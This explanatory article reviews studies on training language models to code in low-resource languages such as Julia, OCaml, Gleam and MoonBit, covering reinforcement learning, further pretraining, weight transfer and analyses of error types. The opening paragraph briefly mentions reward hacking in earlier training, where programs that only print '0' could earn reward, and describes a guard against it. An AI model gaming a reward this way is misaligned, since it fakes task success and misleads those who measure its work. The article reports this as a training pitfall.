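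The researchers chose problems by difficulty because the GRPO formula implies that a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. They rewarded programs mainly for the share of tests passed, with a smaller reward for code that compiled or came close. To prevent the kind of cheating seen in Agnostics, they ignored any group of programs in which none earned the full reward. A program that only prints `0` therefore affects training only when another program in its group solves the problem, and the successful program then scores higher.

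The table shows pass@1 on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, in percent.

| Language | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia | 9 | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Ballerina | 2.9 | 9.9 | 25.0 |

Fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 tested examples doubled the Julia score. The Fortran distillation therefore seems to have failed more because its answers were unfiltered than because distillation is weak in general, although Julia is also an easier starting point.

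The final Julia score of 39.2% is well above the 25% from Agnostics. It is also above the 33.5% that the untrained 8B model scores in Python, so by the earlier calculation, training closed 123% of the gap. The untrained Python score is therefore a poor estimate of the ceiling, since the model's Python could also improve with training. The training examples also asked for reasoning in comments before the code, which may have improved the model's problem solving as well as its Julia.

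The paper also reports two different MultiPL-E scores in Julia for the untrained model, 44.0% and 28.3%, and two for the final model, 68.6% and 63.5%. Samaraweera and colleagues claim a lead of 7.6 points over Agnostics on that benchmark, but the lower final score would reduce it to about 2.5 points. In Ballerina, reinforcement learning raised the contest score but lowered the MultiPL-E score from 56.0% to 49.7%, so practice on one kind of task may worsen results on another.

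Choosing problems of the right difficulty seems to matter a lot. When the researchers used 500 problems of random difficulty for Julia, the model scored 52.2% on MultiPL-E, lower than after fine-tuning alone (57.9%). They put the total cost of training their Julia model at $54, compared with an estimated $320 for an Agnostics model.

OCaml remains difficult. In *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3.5 9B to translate programs from six languages into 25 others. The share of correct translations rose from 52% to 66% overall, but the gains were very uneven:

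| Target language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 29.9 | 86.8 |
| Perl | 9.2 | 67.8 |
| Lua | 26.7 | 76.4 |
| Julia | 40.5 | 78.9 |
| Clojure | 33.3 | 37.4 |
| OCaml | 32.0 | 35.1 |
| Racket | 29.5 | 27.0 |
| Ada | 14.1 | 15.8 |

Ruby and Perl have plenty of public code, so the model had probably learned them much better than its scores before reinforcement learning suggest. The training may have fixed something simple, such as how the translated programs read input or present output. The researchers attribute the poor results in OCaml, Clojure, Racket and Ada to their distance from the source languages, describing them as functional or declarative. That description fits the first three, but Ada is imperative. The researchers also suggest that the model may not have learned these languages well enough or may break the output rules.

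OCaml also gained the least in Agnostics, though it started almost as close to zero as Fortran. Its unusual shell and libraries can't be the only reason if a different team got the same result with different problems. The amount of code can't explain it either, since Fortran has about as little. The more likely cause is that a model can write Fortran much as it writes Python or C, with loops and changing variables, while OCaml programs usually have a different structure and must satisfy a stricter type checker.

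### More pretraining for Gleam and MoonBit

Ordinary code is still the best training material for languages that a model has barely seen. Giagnorio and colleagues collected recent Gleam and MoonBit files from GitHub, along with the official documentation, and compared two ways of using them.

Further pretraining used whole files and the documentation, which came to 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. Fine-tuning used only functions with written descriptions. Most code has none, so this left 3.6 million tokens for Gleam and 0.5 million for MoonBit.

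Because further pretraining harms a model's ability to follow instructions, the researchers started from the "base" version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, which hadn't yet learned to do so. They then added the ability by simple arithmetic on the model's parameters:

```
new model = base after Gleam pretraining + (instruction model − original base)
```

The difference in brackets is the change that Qwen's developers made to the model's parameters when they trained it to follow instructions. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the original base model, 0.53 in the instruction model and 0.46 after pretraining on Gleam. Its value in the new model is 0.46 + (0.53 − 0.50), or 0.49. Doing this for all 32 billion parameters needs no training and no GPU.

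The table gives pass@1 in percent. "Untrained" refers to the instruction model as Qwen released it.

| Language | Benchmark | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Further pretraining | Pretraining and weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleam | HumanEval | 6.5 | 24.7 | 33.0 | 56.2 |
| Gleam | MBPP | 9.8 | 34.0 | 47.4 | 53.8 |
| Gleam | McEval-Hard | 0.4 | 3.0 | 12.5 | 26.1 |
| MoonBit | HumanEval | 11.0 | 34.7 | 41.6 | 50.7 |
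| MoonBit | MBPP | 17.8 | 37.4 | 44.8 | 53.0 |
| MoonBit | McEval-Hard | 0.9 | 10.9 | 25.9 | 32.6 |

Further pretraining beat fine-tuning in every row, and weight transfer raised the score further each time. On McEval-Hard, the final model scored about as high in MoonBit as the untrained model did in Racket (33.0%). In Gleam it scored 26.1%, far below the untrained model's 48.4% in Julia and 70.6% in Python.

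The much smaller Qwen 3 8B also did well after the same treatment, solving 51.9% of the HumanEval problems in Gleam, compared with 23.6% for a fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B. Weight transfer didn't help it on McEval-Hard in MoonBit, where it scored 19.9% before and 19.8% after. The method also requires both the base and instruction versions of a model, which rules out most commercial models, as well as Qwen 3 32B, which had no base version available.

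Fourteen million tokens is tiny by pretraining standards, but training on them raised the MoonBit score on hard problems from under 1% to about 26% before any weight transfer. MoonBit code was almost entirely new to Qwen, whereas StarCoderBase had already seen Lua and OCaml code. The same method would probably do less for Lua, Julia or OCaml, because most current models have already seen public code in those languages.

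## How training changes the mix of errors

Qwen 3 4B solved more contest problems in all five languages after reinforcement learning. It could have learned the languages' grammar, learned which functions exist, or become better at contest problems in general. To find out what had improved, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues labelled the mistakes in programs the model wrote before and after training.

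### Seven kinds of mistake

The researchers used o3 to draft their error categories. They gave it a file of failed R programs, each with its code, expected output, actual output and any error message, and asked for 10 to 12 themes that would cover every failure. They told o3 to look for the root cause of a failure instead of its symptom, and to use only the programs in the file. It returned 11 themes, which the researchers edited, keeping the seven they considered relevant. They don't say which four they dropped.

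The table paraphrases their definitions. The examples are additions, mostly from the mistakes described earlier.

| Theme | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax errors and typos | Missing commas, unmatched parentheses and other slips that stop the compiler from parsing the code | `7 // 2` under LuaJIT |
| Input reading | Misreading the input, which leaves variables empty or malformed | `readline()` in an R script |
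| Uninitialized variables | Using a variable that the program never defined | Adding to `total` in a top-level Julia loop |
| Data types and conversion | Wrong conversions or misused types that cause errors, warnings or wrong results | Printing `total / count` as a decimal in OCaml |
| Function misuse and missing libraries | Calling functions that don't exist, passing the wrong arguments or forgetting an import | Calling `split` on a Lua string |
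| Logic flaws | Programs that compile and run but give wrong answers because of faulty logic or conditions | Always taking the largest coin when a different choice needs fewer coins |
| Output formatting | The right result in the wrong layout | Printing `[1] 6` instead of `6` in R |

A program can have several kinds of error at once. An OCaml program with an unmatched parenthesis may also call a function that doesn't exist and use an approach that could never work.

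Only the logic theme is clearly about solving the problem, while most of the others are about the language. But wrong list indices in Lua and forgotten blanks in Fortran strings seem to fit the definition of logic flaws, although they are mistakes about the language. Correct but slow programs don't have a theme of their own.

### OCaml before and after

For each language, the researchers sampled 100 problems from their contest benchmark and took five programs per problem from the untrained model and five from the trained one. Claude Sonnet 4 then labelled the mistakes in each program. The paper's text gives these figures for OCaml:

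| Theme | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax errors | 55% | 35% |
| Function misuse and missing libraries | 60% | 32% |
| Logic flaws | 18% | 25% |

The researchers report that the untrained model made substantially more basic mistakes in general, but they give no figures in the text for the other four themes.

The first two figures in the "before" column add up to 115%, so at least 15% of the untrained model's programs had both kinds of mistake. After training they add up to 67%, so at least a third of the programs had neither. Training cut the share of programs with syntax errors by 20 percentage points, but the model's score on the whole benchmark rose only from 1% to 7%.

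The two large drops are too big to be chance. The rise in logic flaws is less certain because five attempts at the same problem tend to be similar, so 500 programs give less information than 500 unrelated ones would. The seven-point rise would be about 2.7 times its standard error if all the attempts were independent, but only 1.2 times if the five attempts at each problem were identical, which could easily be chance. The true ratio is somewhere between the two.

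The reward probably explains why the basic mistakes fell so much. All passing OCaml programs have valid syntax and call functions that exist, so the model gets rewarded for using `float_of_int` or reading a line of input correctly on many different problems. A clever method for one problem earns a reward mainly on that problem. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with the numbers.

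Some of the drop in function misuse may have little to do with OCaml itself. The theme includes errors from missing libraries, and the OCaml harness has an unusual set of libraries that the training prompt doesn't mention. The model would have had to learn by trial and error what works in this set-up, and that knowledge would be less useful on a programmer's own machine. The researchers scored the OCaml model only on contest problems in the same harness, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over.

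### Whether the logic flaws were already there

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues argue that more logic flaws show up after training because training removed the shallow mistakes that had hidden them, so the rise isn't a bad sign. When a program is full of syntax errors and invented functions, they write, it is very hard to tell whether its algorithm is right.

Their own definition allows a rough test. A program counts as having a logic flaw only if it compiles and runs, which a program with a syntax error can't do. If Sonnet 4 applied the definition strictly, it found all its logic flaws among the programs without syntax errors:

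```
before training:  18 / (100 − 55) = 18 / 45 = 40%
after training:   25 / (100 − 35) = 25 / 65 = 38%
```

By this measure, the model's reasoning got neither better nor worse. About 40% of the programs that could be parsed had a logic flaw both before and after training, but more programs could be parsed afterward. At an unchanged rate of 40%, logic flaws would appear in 26% of the trained model's programs, and Sonnet 4 found them in 25%.

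The calculation is only an illustration, because the themes overlap in ways the paper doesn't report. A call to a function that doesn't exist stops an OCaml program just as a syntax error does, so the calculation should leave out those programs too. Before training, programs with neither mistake made up at most 40% of the total, and at least 18% if they included every program with a logic flaw. Between 45% and 100% of them therefore had a logic flaw. After training, the same method gives a range of 38% to 76%. The ranges overlap, so the model's reasoning could have improved or got worse.

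It's also possible that Sonnet 4 applied the definition loosely and marked logic flaws in programs that couldn't run. Dividing by the number of programs without syntax errors would then make no sense, and the rise from 18% to 25% might be real.

The model's Python score is a better clue. Before training, Qwen 3 4B failed 66% of the contest problems in Python, a language it writes well, presumably in most cases because it used a wrong or slow method. It should have used bad methods about as often in OCaml, but Sonnet 4 found logic flaws in only 18% of the OCaml programs. Most likely, many more programs had logic flaws that other mistakes hid. Even the 25% found after training is far below what the Python score implies. If further training made the model as good at OCaml as it is at Python, the share of programs with visible logic flaws would probably keep rising for some time.

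Training for Lua, Julia or R barely changed the Python score, which also suggests that it did little to improve problem solving. There is no such figure for the OCaml model.

The untrained model's few valid OCaml programs were probably short answers to easy problems. After training, the model also wrote valid code for harder problems, where it is more likely to choose a bad method. A constant rate of 40% could therefore hide a small improvement in reasoning.

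Larger and newer models show a different pattern. Among the OCaml programs that compiled in Lang and colleagues' LeetCode tests, 83% of GPT-3.5's failed a test or ran out of time, compared with 40% of GPT-5's. Between those two models, OpenAI improved both their ability to write OCaml and their problem solving, whereas reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 4B seems to have improved mainly its ability to write OCaml.

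### Lua, Julia, R and Fortran

For the other four languages, the paper presents its results only as radar charts, with one spoke for each theme. A point farther out on a spoke means that more programs had that kind of mistake. The researchers describe all four charts in one sentence, reporting the same patterns as in OCaml.

That presumably refers to the direction of the changes more than their size. In the models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested, syntax errors were typically less than 10% of the failures in Lua, R and Julia. If Qwen 3 4B started at a similar level, its share of syntax errors in these languages could not have fallen by 20 points. It may have started higher, because it is a much smaller model and contest programs are longer than single functions.

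The paper also does not make clear whether the percentages are of all programs or only of the failed ones. The difference hardly matters in OCaml, where nearly every program failed, but it does in Lua, where the trained model solved many more problems.

### How reliable the labels are

The themes come from R, and the researchers used them for all five languages. Input reading probably has its own theme because it is so awkward in R. A list based on OCaml failures might have separated ordinary type mismatches from confusion between `/` and `/.`, or included a theme for pattern matches that leave out a case. One based on Fortran might have had a theme for arrays and string lengths. Using the same list for every language makes the languages easier to compare but puts quite different mistakes under the same heading.

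Sonnet 4 assigned the labels, and the paper reports no human check of them. Sonnet 4 solved only 6% of the same contest problems in OCaml when writing code without reasoning. Reading code is easier than writing it, and a model that can't solve a problem may still notice a missing parenthesis. Judging whether an algorithm is right is harder, particularly when the code is also broken. The logic labels are therefore probably the least reliable of the three, and the argument about hidden flaws depends on them most.

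Models can label errors well in some conditions. In the Cangjie study, two models reproduced almost all of a researcher's labels, but they had the error messages and gave each program only one label. The Agnostics paper doesn't mention whether Sonnet 4 received error messages. The OCaml compiler would have been a simpler and more reliable way to identify syntax errors.

Sonnet 4's labelling errors would largely cancel out in a comparison if they were the same for programs written before and after training, but they may not have been. A labeller might well stop after finding three mistakes in a program with six, which would make the untrained model look better than it was.

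The labels cover only one base model, Qwen 3 4B, and one training run per language. Nobody knows how much the mix of errors would differ between runs, or whether Phi 4 Mini or DeepSeek Coder, which gained less from the training, would show the same shift.

### Syntax errors after more code in Gleam and MoonBit

Giagnorio and colleagues used a cruder but firmer measure, their split between syntax errors and all other failures, which takes no judgment.

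Syntax errors at first made up most of the failures in Gleam and MoonBit. Fine-tuning and further pretraining each cut that share to less than 20% for every combination of model and language. Examples in the prompt had a weaker effect. With five examples, syntax errors were still about half of the two Qwen models' failures in MoonBit.

A model apparently doesn't need much data to learn a language's grammar. The MoonBit fine-tuning set had only half a million tokens. But knowing the grammar isn't enough, and the Qwen 2.5 Coder model fine-tuned for Gleam solved just 3% of the hard problems, even though most of its failures were no longer about syntax. Many of the remaining failures could still be mistakes about the language, since MoonBit and Gleam both check types before a program runs and reject calls to functions that don't exist.

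Constrained decoding could remove syntax errors without any training, because it prevents a model from writing any token that would break the grammar. Giagnorio and colleagues left it for future work and pointed out that it doesn't account for a language's libraries, its conventions or whether the program is correct. With Qwen 3 4B in OCaml, it would have removed the syntax errors but not the misused functions, which were even more common.

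### When weight transfer brings syntax errors back

Weight transfer, the last step of the method, raised the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, but it changed the errors in opposite ways in the two models. The syntax error counts in the table come from the paper. The counts of other failures are calculated from its pass rates, with 7,360 programs for each model and language.

| Model | Language | Syntax errors, before → after transfer | Other failures, before → after transfer | Syntax errors as a share of failures |
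|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Gleam | 752 → 571 | 4,136 → 3,420 | 15% → 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | MoonBit | 645 → 171 | 3,898 → 3,785 | 14% → 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Gleam | 460 → 521 | 5,676 → 3,741 | 7% → 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | MoonBit | 545 → 1,863 | 4,303 → 2,756 | 11% → 40% |

In the 32B model, syntax errors fell in both Gleam and MoonBit. In the 8B model, they rose slightly in Gleam and more than tripled in MoonBit, where they affected a quarter of its programs. The 8B model's MoonBit score still went up on two of the three benchmarks, because other failures fell by more.

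New syntax errors may be hiding some of the roughly 1,500 semantic failures that disappeared from the 8B model's MoonBit programs. A program with a bad method that now also has a syntax error is counted under syntax errors instead. But this can't explain the whole drop, since the model also passed more often. Of the programs that obeyed the grammar, 37% were correct before the transfer and 50% after it. Those that obeyed it after the transfer may have been the easier ones, so this comparison probably overstates the improvement a little.

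The change also lowered the share of individual tests that the 8B model passed on HumanEval in MoonBit, from 48.0% to 46.6%, even though the share of problems it solved rose from 36.8% to 44.4%. The programs that failed were passing fewer of their tests than before. The researchers' explanation is that a program with a syntax error fails all its tests, whereas one with a small flaw in its logic usually passes some.

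Giagnorio and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the 8B model's limited capacity. They think it lost some of its MoonBit syntax in exchange for better reasoning and a better grasp of instructions. That may be right, but the two models differ in more than size. Qwen 3 8B is a reasoning model and Qwen 2.5 Coder isn't, so the transfer to the 8B model also brought in lengthy reasoning. Capacity alone also doesn't explain why syntax errors rose by 242% in MoonBit but only 13% in Gleam. A 32B reasoning model would have helped separate the two explanations, but Qwen 3 32B has no public base version.

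If a company wants an assistant for its own language, a transfer that takes almost no resources can undo part of what the model learned in pretraining. This loss would show up in a count of programs that fail to parse, but not in the overall score.

### Explanations with and without code

Wong and colleagues compared two methods for having CodeLlama repair its own programs. In the first, the model had no fine-tuning and used explanations written by GPT-3.5. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on about 400 complete repairs, each with an explanation and corrected code that passed the tests. It then had to write both the explanation and the code itself. Each method had four rounds to fix a program.

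The researchers used the number of syntax errors as a sign of how well the model had learned the language. The table gives average counts after the last round for CodeLlama 7B Instruct, across two benchmarks with around 160 problems each.

| Stage | Perl, Go and Swift | Python, JavaScript and Java |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 41.0 | 16.1 |
| Repair without help | 36.4 | 17.1 |
| Repair with GPT-3.5's explanations | 30.9 | 20.2 |
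| Repair after fine-tuning on explanations and code | 16.9 | 15.3 |

In the three low-resource languages, fine-tuning cut syntax errors by more than half and brought them close to the level of the popular languages. Explanations alone cut them by a quarter. In the popular languages, fine-tuning made almost no difference and explanations alone made things slightly worse, mostly because the model introduced errors into JavaScript that had been fine.

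Wong and colleagues conclude that models need to see code as well as reasoning in a language they know badly. Their comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of seeing code, because only the method with code used fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on explanations alone would have been a fairer comparison. Still, the quality of the explanations can't account for the result. In the low-resource languages, GPT-4 rated 87% of the fine-tuned model's own explanations as good, compared with 91% of GPT-3.5's, yet more of the fine-tuned model's programs worked.

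Their definition of a syntax error is also wider than the other two. It covers any error that appears before the program runs, so in Go, Swift and Java it includes type errors and undefined names. The Go compiler also rejects unused variables. This is probably why Java had more "syntax errors" on the first attempt than Perl, although the model had seen far more Java.

The definition of a syntax error makes the gains look different across languages. On HumanEval, the fine-tuned model made about 44 fewer syntax errors in Swift, and about 40 more programs passed. In Perl it made only five fewer, but about 35 more programs passed. Perl checks very little before it runs a program, so a mistake about the language usually causes a crash or a wrong answer, which the syntax-error count leaves out. The fine-tuned model may have learned as much about Perl as about Swift, with most of the improvement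 in Perl appearing as fewer crashes and wrong answers.
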